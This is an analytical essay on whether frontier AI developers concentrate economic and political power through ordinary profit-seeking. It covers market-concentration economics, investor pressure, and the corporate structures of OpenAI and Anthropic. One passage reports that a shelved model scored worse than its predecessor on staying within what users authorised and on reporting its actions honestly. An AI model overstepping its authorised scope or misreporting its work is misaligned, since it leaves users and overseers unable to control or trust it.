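# Whether Profit Maximisation by AI Developers Concentrates Power Without Malicious Intent

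## The claim and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are the few companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell access to models that write, program and reason about many subjects, and they need very large sums of money to do it. Policy researchers, economists and at least one developer's chief executive have asked whether this business will concentrate economic and political power.

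Many accounts of how AI could concentrate power involve a villain, such as an executive or a head of state who uses AI to seize control. The claim here is that developers will gain power through ordinary profit maximisation, which means choosing prices, investments and products to make the owners' return as large as possible. "Without malicious intent" means without any wish to harm or rule over other people, though a company may still intend to win a market.

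### The chain of steps

Firms seek profit whatever their leaders would prefer, because investors can withhold money and rivals can take customers. Training a leading model costs so much that few firms can stay in the business. Those that stay can earn more by owning the chips and data centres they depend on, and by selling finished products in competition with their own customers. Meanwhile, employers replace workers with AI, so more of the economy's productive capacity belongs to whoever owns the systems. The owners then use their wealth, and other people's dependence on them, to gain political power.

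An invented case shows how each step towards concentrated power can look innocent, with nobody involved wanting to rule. A developer borrows heavily to train a new model because last year's no longer sells. It builds a data centre because renting one costs more. Its sales staff notice that thousands of customers use the model to review contracts, so it launches its own contract-review product. Law firms buy the product and hire fewer juniors. When a legislature drafts a bill on AI, the committee calls the developer's engineers to testify because hardly anyone else understands the systems, and the bill comes out much as the developer hoped.

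Competition and law can each stop profit-seeking from concentrating power. If other firms can build or copy a comparable model, prices fall and customers keep most of the gain. Laws can block mergers, tax profits or make developers pay for harm they cause. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, adds other possibilities in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Developers might shift their spending from training to the computation a model uses while it answers, which could let many more firms reach the frontier. Automated AI research might not give anyone a runaway lead. People who hold power now, including voters and the press, will also try hard to keep it.

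People who accept the general picture disagree about which step matters most. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI had stopped improving at that point, she would have expected only moderate concentration, within the historical range. Her more extreme forecast depends on AI coming to do most or all human work. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. By contrast, she thought existing systems had already put society on the path to disempowering most people, without anything like superintelligence, as she explained in the institute's *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power* (2024).

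A related dispute is whether advanced AI will drastically increase economies of scale. In the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's summary of her own work, a reader pressed the writer Wei Dai's argument that it will, because the difficulty of coordinating people limits how large a firm can usefully grow, and copies of one AI system would coordinate far more easily. Hadshar was not convinced, replying that very large organisations may lose inventiveness and that a fault in one system would hit every copy at once. Her better reply, which bears on profit-seeking developers, was that scale favours a single winner only if that winner also has much better AI than everyone else. If many firms own equally good systems, they can all grow.

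### From chips to applications

The AI industry consists of several kinds of business that buy from one another. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large general model that other products build on. For example, when a clerk uses an application to review a contract, the application sends the clerk's question to a foundation model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre that often belongs to a cloud company. Part of the clerk's subscription fee pays for the model, the data centre and the chips.

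Frontier developers work mainly in the model layer, and some of their suppliers hold stronger market positions than they do. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. So even if AI concentrates profit, much of it may go to chip makers and cloud companies. Google profits from more than one layer because it both trains models and rents out computing capacity.

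### Concentration, market power and power

Talk of "concentrated power" in AI often runs together facts about market shares, facts about prices and facts about politics.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

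For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squared shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an index of 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the largest firm in the example has 40 per cent of sales but contributes more than half of the index. If the two smallest firms merge, their contribution rises from 500 to 900, and the index rises to 3,400.

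The figures from Stead and Hobbs look quite different on this scale. Nvidia's 83 per cent contributes 6,889, and the rest of the chip market can add at most 289. Three cloud companies that split two-thirds of capacity evenly would together contribute only about 1,480, using capacity as a rough substitute for sales. A few firms dominate each market, but only the chip market is close to a monopoly. The index also depends on how the market is defined, and because it measures one market at a time, it doesn't show when a firm is strong in several layers.

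Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above its cost without losing its customers to rivals. Concentration does not guarantee it. Suppose two developers with equally good models each have half the market, for an index of 5,000, and each spends $2 to serve a given amount of text. If one charges $3, the other can offer $2.90 and take its customers, and the undercutting stops only near $2. This assumes that customers can switch easily and both firms have capacity to spare. A price near $2 also leaves neither firm with anything to pay for training, so it may not last. A small software company can also have market power, even in a crowded industry, if moving to another supplier would take its customers months of work.

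Stead and Hobbs define power in the political sense as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. A company can have market power without political power. The maker of the only drug for a rare disease, for example, can charge far above cost and still lose every vote on taxes and drug prices. Size alone does not show that a company has political power either, and even the largest companies are currently small relative to the world economy. According to 80,000 Hours, none earns as much as 1 per cent of global output.

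AI developers can also gain political influence before they make a profit. In the 2024 Future of Life Institute interview, Javorsky remarked that no frontier developer yet had a viable business model, and also described how strongly technology companies' lobbying influenced AI rules. Investors will fund years of losses if they expect a company to become dominant, and the company can gain allies in government in the meantime.

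According to Stead and Hobbs, extreme concentration requires that AI let an actor gain power, that the actor use that power to disempower most people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In one of their routes to the initial gain, which requires no conspiracy, a developer makes its systems widely available but captures almost all the economic benefit because of how the market works. Showing that this leads to entrenched rule takes much more argument.

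### Who makes the claim

Luke Drago says malice is unnecessary. He co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on what happens to people's bargaining position when AI takes over production. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, he says of companies' continued investment in systems that replace people, "I don't think it's Machiavellian." He argues that most firms will replace workers with AI if it halves their wage bill and does faster, more reliable work.

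Drago's remark is quite persuasive as an account of employers, but employers buy AI, and the saving need not go to the seller. Suppose a law firm could use AI to cut $5 million from its $10 million wage bill. If several developers offer equally good models, competition might push the price down towards the cost of running them, say $200,000, leaving about $4.8 million for the firm or its clients. If only one developer has a good enough model, it can charge nearly the whole $5 million. The same people lose their jobs in both cases, but whether the developer grows rich depends on its market power, which Drago's remark does not establish.

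Javorsky describes a few companies racing to build general-purpose AI systems, taking growing risks and leaving society to bear the consequences, in part because the law seldom makes them liable. She does not object to AI as such, and thinks specialised systems for science or medicine could spread power more widely. Her argument is about incentives, so it does not depend on the executives' motives. Her institute, the Future of Life Institute, has acted on this argument with a grant programme of up to $4 million. In its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the institute asks for, among other things, ways to reward companies for sharing benefits "rather than profit maximisation". It also warns of governments that use AI for surveillance and control, so its concern extends beyond the claim about profit.

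Remarks by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, are harder to use as evidence for the claim. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes him as uneasy about a concentration of power that happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". The transcript from The Singju Post (2026) suggests he was talking about luck rather than profit. The interviewer had asked whether he was the right person for so important a position, and he was referring to the "certain randomness" in who ends up leading such fast-growing companies. He came closer to the claim a moment later, when he described his work as preserving a balance of power "against the natural grain of this technology".

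In a January 2026 essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracy rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may fail if people lose the leverage this gives them. This supports the last step in the chain, from replacing workers to political power, but it does not show that profit-seeking will lead developers through all the earlier steps.

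Hadshar reports that the experts she and her colleagues consulted disagree about whether economic forces or deliberate seizures of power are the greater danger. This comes from conversations, not a survey, so it doesn't show how many hold each view. She gives economic forces more weight than her colleague Tom Davidson does, though they both take each danger seriously. She worries most about the two combining, because great wealth makes a later seizure easier and a seizure makes it easier to gather wealth. Hadshar thinks it would be hard for power to reach a single person without a deliberate grab, but economic forces could more easily leave it with a group of companies or a whole sector, which is still a very small part of humanity.

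### Structural risk

Harm of the kind Drago describes is called structural risk. It arises from the incentives actors face, without an accident or anyone's wish to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because discussion of AI risk had settled into two categories, misuse by bad people and accidents in faulty systems. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to look further back, at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

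Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway system before the First World War. Armies moved by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or risk being caught unprepared. On one prominent reading, this helped turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war, even though the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also name two economic cases relevant here: monopolistic markets, if AI gives larger firms increasing returns to scale, and the displacement of workers, if AI makes it more attractive to replace labour with capital.

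Calling a risk structural is a claim about what would happen if one person behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the level of risk would stay much the same, so the remedy has to change everyone's incentives, for example through regulation or liability. A risk can be structural even if some of the people involved have bad motives.

They apply this to an early 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking system. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A more careful engineer might have left the system on, but would have faced the same competitors and the same threat to the unit. The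 corresponding question for AI developers is whether a different chief executive with the same investors and rivals would make much the same choices.

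## Whether well-meaning leaders can depart from profit-seeking

Leaders of a frontier developer who sincerely want to share its gains and avoid holding too much power might still act much as a greedier team would. Firms that give profit away may grow more slowly than firms that reinvest it, and so fall behind. A developer that needs outside investment to train its next model must also offer investors a return.

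### Selection among firms

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx explained capitalists' behaviour by their incentives rather than their intent. He said in the preface that he dealt with capitalists only as personifications of economic categories, and that he could not hold individuals responsible for the social relations that had formed them. Later in the book he wrote that competition compels each capitalist to keep extending his capital merely to preserve it. A mill owner who shortens the working day out of kindness still has higher costs than the mill next door.

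The economist Armen Alchian went further in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) by dropping the assumption that owners try to maximise profit. Owners cannot know in advance which choices will be profitable. Firms that make a profit, whether through skill, imitation or luck, survive, and those that make losses disappear. Alchian compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have travellers on it, without knowing why anyone chose it.

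However, Alchian's condition for survival was positive profit, not maximum profit. A generous firm that covers its costs can meet it. The argument that generous firms lose influence therefore also depends on their growing more slowly than firms that maximise profit.

Take two developers that each start with $10 billion of capital and earn 20 per cent on it every year. One reinvests everything. The other gives half its profit to social aims and so grows by 10 per cent a year. After ten years the first has about $62 billion and the second about $26 billion. The first firm's share of their joint capital is

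$$\frac{1.2^{10}}{1.2^{10}+1.1^{10}} = \frac{6.19}{6.19+2.59} \approx 0.70$$

The generous firm is still profitable and more than twice its original size, but its share of the two firms' combined capital has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how much the generous firm gives away and how much both firms earn. If the generous firm gives away a tenth of its profit instead of half, its rival ends up with only 54 per cent. If both firms earn 5 per cent instead of 20, giving away half leaves the rival with 56 per cent. Generosity may also pay for part of itself, for instance by attracting researchers who would refuse to work elsewhere. But to keep pace while giving away half, the firm would have to earn 40 per cent instead of 20, and a good reputation seems unlikely to raise its profit that much.

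Market power weakens competitive selection for profit-seeking. If competition has already pushed a developer's price down to about its cost of $2, spending an extra 20 cents per sale on some public benefit means either losing money or raising the price and losing customers. A developer with the same cost but no close rival could charge $3, spend the 20 cents and still make 80 cents per sale. The competition that would disperse power therefore also removes the freedom to be generous, so relying on good leaders to share the gains means relying on them to have market power.

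Developers show some sign of feeling the pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, read the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is close to Marx's account of competition, although a company raising money also has reason to present its most ambitious plan as necessary.

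### Dependence on investors

The two firms in the example grew mainly by reinvesting profits. Training costs are too high for frontier developers to do the same, so they have raised money from outside, and selection by investors has mattered most.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 shows how much money is involved. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the initial sale raised a record $81.3 billion. After the banks took up their option on extra shares, Anthropic had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale to seven technology companies added $26 billion. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

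The company needs the money because it has promised to spend far more. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, so the company may well be able to pay. But whatever its leaders value, it has to keep growing quickly or keep raising money.

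Investors can influence a company without holding votes. The seven private buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC, and all received shares that carry no vote on general matters. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Suppliers also hold contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for example, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery milestones. Zinner cautions that holding such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

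Once a company has the money, though, it has some room to act against its investors' wishes. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an adviser on AI standards proposes that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If Anthropic's commitments for the year fell due evenly, it would owe about $17 billion over 90 days. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing. It could afford several delays of that length even if sales stopped, but it could not meet $900 billion of commitments from savings. A rich developer can therefore miss a quarter's target despite investor pressure, but it is much less free to choose a permanently smaller business.

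### OpenAI's changing structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit because its founders wanted to work without having to produce a financial return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity, promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", and predicted that the work would need substantial resources.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. The company capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. A cap that high matters only if the company succeeds on an extraordinary scale. One developer might then capture a large part of the economy's gains, so the cap directly addressed the worry about concentration.

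The non-profit's control was tested in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Within days, Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run a frontier developer without staff and computing capacity.

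At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its non-profit would give up control of the business. A 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the non-profit would keep control. The recapitalisation of October 2025 then removed the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and kept the right to appoint the company's board. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

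Exchanging its claim on returns above the cap for a 26 per cent stake gave the Foundation more if the company has a modest success and less if it has an enormous one. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at ten times that sum, and nobody else had a claim. If the company ended up worth $50 billion, the investors would take all of it under the cap, whereas the stake would give the Foundation $13 billion. If the company ended up worth $1 trillion, the Foundation would get $900 billion under the cap but only $260 billion from the stake. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough, which narrows that gap but does not close it.

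This history fits the investor mechanism well, since OpenAI's leaders adopted an unusual limit on profit and dropped it when they needed much more money. But leaders who wanted to be richer or more powerful might have made the same changes, so we can't tell from this case whether the changes came from investor pressure or from what the leaders wanted. The case does show that officials could preserve a part of the structure that investors had little reason to defend.

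### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders built in protections from the start. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

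Directors of a public benefit corporation are legally allowed to turn money down. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who explains this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him a bad owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price, though nothing guarantees that they would have refused. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly.

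Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect some of its directors. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of the seven directors, preferred shareholders elected one, and the trust elected four (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Under the new charter, shareholders elect three in a general vote and the trust still elects four. However, Ortutay reports that the trust cannot appoint or remove one of its four directors without the consent of a board committee, which the founders are expected to control. That director could cast the deciding vote on a divided board.

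The trust's power has other limits. Gadinis notes that it cannot make everyday decisions, so if it disagrees with management it must remove directors, which is laborious. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep holding them until the case ends.

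The founders gained a further protection when the company listed. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the purpose as helping to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Buyers accepted this, as many technology investors do. Of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Investors evidently don't insist on control when they expect a company to do well.

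So Anthropic's leaders have more freedom to forgo profit than the simple account of investor pressure suggests. But the arrangement that gives them this freedom also gives seven people control of the general shareholder vote of a very large company. Their share loses its special power only when fewer than three of the founders remain in the group that holds it. The structure is meant to resist one source of concentrated power, but it has created another, even if the founders use their control exactly as they promise.

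Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million ordinary shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so the seven pledges together come to about $112 billion. This differs from the earlier example, in which the firm gave away profit that it could have reinvested. Anthropic's founders are giving away shares they own personally, so the company keeps its profits and grows as fast as before. The founders also keep their votes, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent of their shares without losing control. Personal giving of this kind avoids the selection problem because it does not change the company's size or market power.

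### What a socially minded developer would charge

A developer that wanted to spread its gains could instead charge less. *The Price of Intelligence* (2025) calculates how much less. It is by Nils Lehr, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. They model a firm with a monopoly over an AI system that can do the work of a given occupation.

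They start from a standard result called Lerner's rule. A firm that maximises profit sets its price $P$ above its marginal cost $MC$ until

$$\frac{P-MC}{P}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 3, the gap between price and cost is a third of the price, so something that costs $10 to supply sells for $15. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a term for the firm's motives:

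$$\frac{P-MC}{P}=\frac{\mathcal{M}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{M}=1-\mu+\mu D+\lambda S$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight the firm puts on the welfare of the average household. A higher weight lowers the price, because cheaper AI benefits its users. The term $D$ depends on which workers compete with the AI, and is positive when they are mostly poor and negative when they are mostly rich. The last term, $\lambda S$, always raises the price. In it, $\lambda$ is the weight the firm puts on avoiding sudden wage losses, and $S$ measures how exposed workers are. Both $D$ and $S$ matter less as AI output grows and workers move to other jobs.

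Lehr and Restrepo then applied the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do each job at half the current labour cost. They set each social weight at 0.5 where it applied. A welfare weight of 0.5 means the firm will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. The table gives the resulting markups, the percentages by which price exceeds marginal cost.

| What the decision-maker values | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
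|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, welfare and a fairer distribution | 15% for low-paid jobs, 14% for high-paid jobs | about 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | above 32%, especially for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| All of these aims | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |
| A social planner concerned with welfare and stable wages | 7% for low-paid jobs, under 1% for high-paid jobs | 0% |

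The profit-only firm charges less at first because human workers still compete with its product. Concern for the distribution of income makes surprisingly little difference, partly because low-paid workers often live in middle-income households. Cashiers' households, for example, are on average at the 42nd percentile of income.

A firm that cares about workers may charge as much as one that cares only about money. For AI that replaces low-paid workers, the firm with every social aim starts at a 33 per cent markup and the profit maximiser at 32 per cent, so an outsider could not at first tell them apart by price. The difference should become visible over time, as the socially minded firm's markup falls to 20 per cent and the profit maximiser's rises to 50 per cent.

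With the demand curve Lehr and Restrepo use, cutting the long-run markup from 50 to 20 per cent nearly doubles sales and costs the firm about 22 per cent of its profit. This is a sizeable departure from profit maximisation, but its effect on power is mixed, because customers keep more money while nearly twice as much work runs on one company's systems.

Competition could produce the same price without any goodwill. In an extension with several identical firms, Lehr and Restrepo divide the profit motive by the number of firms. For two firms that care only about profit, the formula gives a long-run markup of 20 per cent, the same as for a monopolist that gives welfare a weight of 0.5. Within the model, adding a rival that seeks only profit helps customers as much as making the monopolist fairly generous, and the benefit doesn't depend on who runs the company.

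Lehr and Restrepo's model leaves out the fixed cost of training. This omission matters because a real developer that priced like the planner would need subsidies or donations, and one that chose a 20 per cent markup might struggle to fund its next AI model. They also exclude catastrophic risks, so they do not consider a firm that charges more or sells less because its product is dangerous.

There is little evidence on what developers do in practice. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for business customers who had used up what they had bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. Anthropic's stance looks more like the use of market power than pricing for broad access, though a shortage of computing capacity could also explain it. OpenAI's response is what one would expect from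 a company competing for customers.

### Costly acts of restraint

Developers have sometimes given up revenue. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product the next month. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorised and one of whether it reported honestly on its actions.

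This counts against a crude version of the selection argument, in which developers release whatever they can sell. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put anything above profit. Suppose that withholding a model costs $500 million in sales, while releasing it carries a 5 per cent chance of an incident that would cost the company $20 billion. The expected loss from release is $1 billion, so even a company that cared only about profit would withhold the model. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $200 million, and the company gives up a net $300 million by withholding it. Outsiders do not know which case is closer to the truth.

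The details suggest that self-interest could explain much of OpenAI's decision. Business customers have obvious reasons to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so it had new products to sell in the meantime. Restraint would be clearer if a company withheld a model whose harms would fall on people who were neither customers nor able to sue, while a rival was ready to take the sales.

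Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department comes closer to a departure from profit-seeking. In early 2026 the company refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The refusal may have won it some customers and recruits. But the company knew it was provoking its own government, and most of the people protected by the surveillance ban were not paying customers.

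Slowing down is a harder sacrifice to make alone. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. If one developer slows alone, its customers can move to faster rivals, and the most capable models keep improving at nearly the same rate. A sincere leader could therefore believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to go first.

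An industry-wide slowdown could also benefit the company that is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Amodei has rejected such suspicions. Angelo reports that he told an interviewer, "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." Since a general slowdown could serve both safety and the leading company's profits, support for it reveals little about motive.

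Amodei (2026) replied to the structural view in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Its examples are safeguards against misuse, careful training, and a willingness to hold back a model when something looks wrong. OpenAI's decision in September supports him on this point, whatever its motive. But these choices concern how safely a company builds its models. A developer can make all of them well and still gain as much computing capacity, as many customers and as much market power as it can.

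## How training costs limit the number of developers

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a developer pays before it makes any sales and which stays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. The marginal cost is what the developer spends on computing to serve each additional customer. If training costs $5 billion, a developer with 500 million customers needs $10 from each of them to recover it, while a rival with 10 million customers needs $500. The smaller firm may have to leave the market even if it is just as well run.

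In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe a large fixed cost for general training, a much smaller one for adapting the model to each use, and a low cost of running it. The same trained model can check code, copyedit a novel and plan a holiday, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries as well as many customers.

### How many firms a market can hold

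A model of competition that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838 turns this into a number. Each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles where customers buy all of it. Suppose that customers spend a fixed total of $S$ a year on AI whatever the price, so that halving the price doubles the quantity they buy. Economists call such demand unit-elastic. If the firms together supply $Q$, the price is $S/Q$. A firm that supplies $q$ of this, at a marginal cost of $c$ per unit, earns the following before it pays for training:

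$$\frac{S}{Q}\,q - c\,q$$

Supplying more gives the firm a larger share of sales but lowers the price on everything it sells. It gains from expanding until

$$\frac{S(Q-q)}{Q^2}=c$$

With $N$ identical firms, each supplies $Q/N$, and the condition gives the price:

$$P=\frac{S}{Q}=\frac{N}{N-1}\,c$$

Each firm's sales are $S/N$, and running costs take the fraction $(N-1)/N$ of them. That leaves one $N$th of $S/N$, which is $S/N^2$. New firms enter as long as this covers the yearly fixed cost $F$, so $N$ is the largest whole number for which

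$$\frac{S}{N^2}\ge F, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N\le\sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which gives a realistic value for $S$. If each developer must spend $5 billion a year on training, there is room for six, because the square root of 200/5 is about 6.3. Each earns about $5.6 billion a year before training costs. A seventh firm would reduce that to $4.1 billion, and all seven would lose money. If training costs $20 billion a year, there is room for only three, because the square root of 200/20 is about 3.2. The price also rises, from 20 per cent above marginal cost with six firms to 50 per cent above it with three.

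A market has to become four times as large to support twice as many firms, because each new firm takes some of the others' sales and lowers their profit on the rest.

The result depends on how hard the firms compete. A firm that expected a price war to leave it unable to cover its training costs would stay out and leave the market to its rival, so fierce price competition can make the market more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra thought developers in 2024 were close to this kind of competition, since their prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that must build capacity before they set prices can end up with Cournot's result instead. Developers commit to chips and data centres well in advance, so Cournot's model is probably the better guide to this industry.

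### When training budgets grow with the market

Developers choose how much to spend on training, though the calculation so far has treated this fixed cost as outside their control. They have reason to spend more when the market is larger, because a slightly better model costs the same to create whether it competes for $20 billion or $200 billion of sales, but brings in far more revenue in the larger market.

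The economist John Sutton worked out the consequences of endogenous sunk costs in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A cost is sunk if a firm cannot recover it when it leaves the market, and endogenous if firms push it up by competing on quality. Suppose the AI market grows tenfold, from $200 billion to $2 trillion. If training still costs $5 billion, the number of developers the market can support rises from six to twenty. If developers respond by raising their training budgets tenfold, to $50 billion, the market can still support only six.

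A version of Sutton's model shows what sets the number instead. Buyers choose the product with the most quality per dollar, and doubling the quality multiplies its fixed cost by $2^\beta$. Firms choose how much quality to offer, and they enter until their earnings only just cover their costs. The number of firms then satisfies

$$N+\frac{1}{N}=2+\frac{\beta}{2}$$

The number of firms the market can support does not depend on the market's size. If doubling quality doubles the cost ($\beta=1$), there is room for two firms. If it multiplies the cost by 16 ($\beta=4$), there is room for about 3.7, and if by 256 ($\beta=8$), about 5.8. When further quality quickly becomes expensive, no firm can gain much by outspending the others, so more of them can survive. Diminishing returns to larger training runs would therefore help to keep the market open.

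Sutton tested his theory on food and drink industries in six countries. A large national market could support many producers of plain goods such as flour. But a few firms dominated even the largest markets for heavily advertised goods such as breakfast cereals, because they had raised their advertising budgets as sales grew.

Korinek and Vipra report that, over about 15 years, developers increased the computing used to train leading models by a factor of 4.1 a year and their spending on it by a factor of 3.09 a year. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If spending kept growing at the same rate, the computing for a leading model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Estimates of training costs usually cover only the final run and leave out failed experiments and researchers' pay. Korinek and Vipra point out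 that such growth in spending must eventually slow, because no industry can grow faster than the economy for ever.

They thought it unclear whether training costs or expected profits would rise faster. Since then, sales have grown very quickly. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If training budgets grew 3.09-fold that year, the ratio of sales to fixed cost rose by about half, and the number of firms the market could support rose by nearly a quarter. This comparison is rough, because the growth rate for training comes from earlier years. Despite the growth in sales, no newcomer has come close to the two leaders' revenue. You and Bye report that every other company devoted to developing models had annual revenue below $1 billion.

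### Chips, researchers and data

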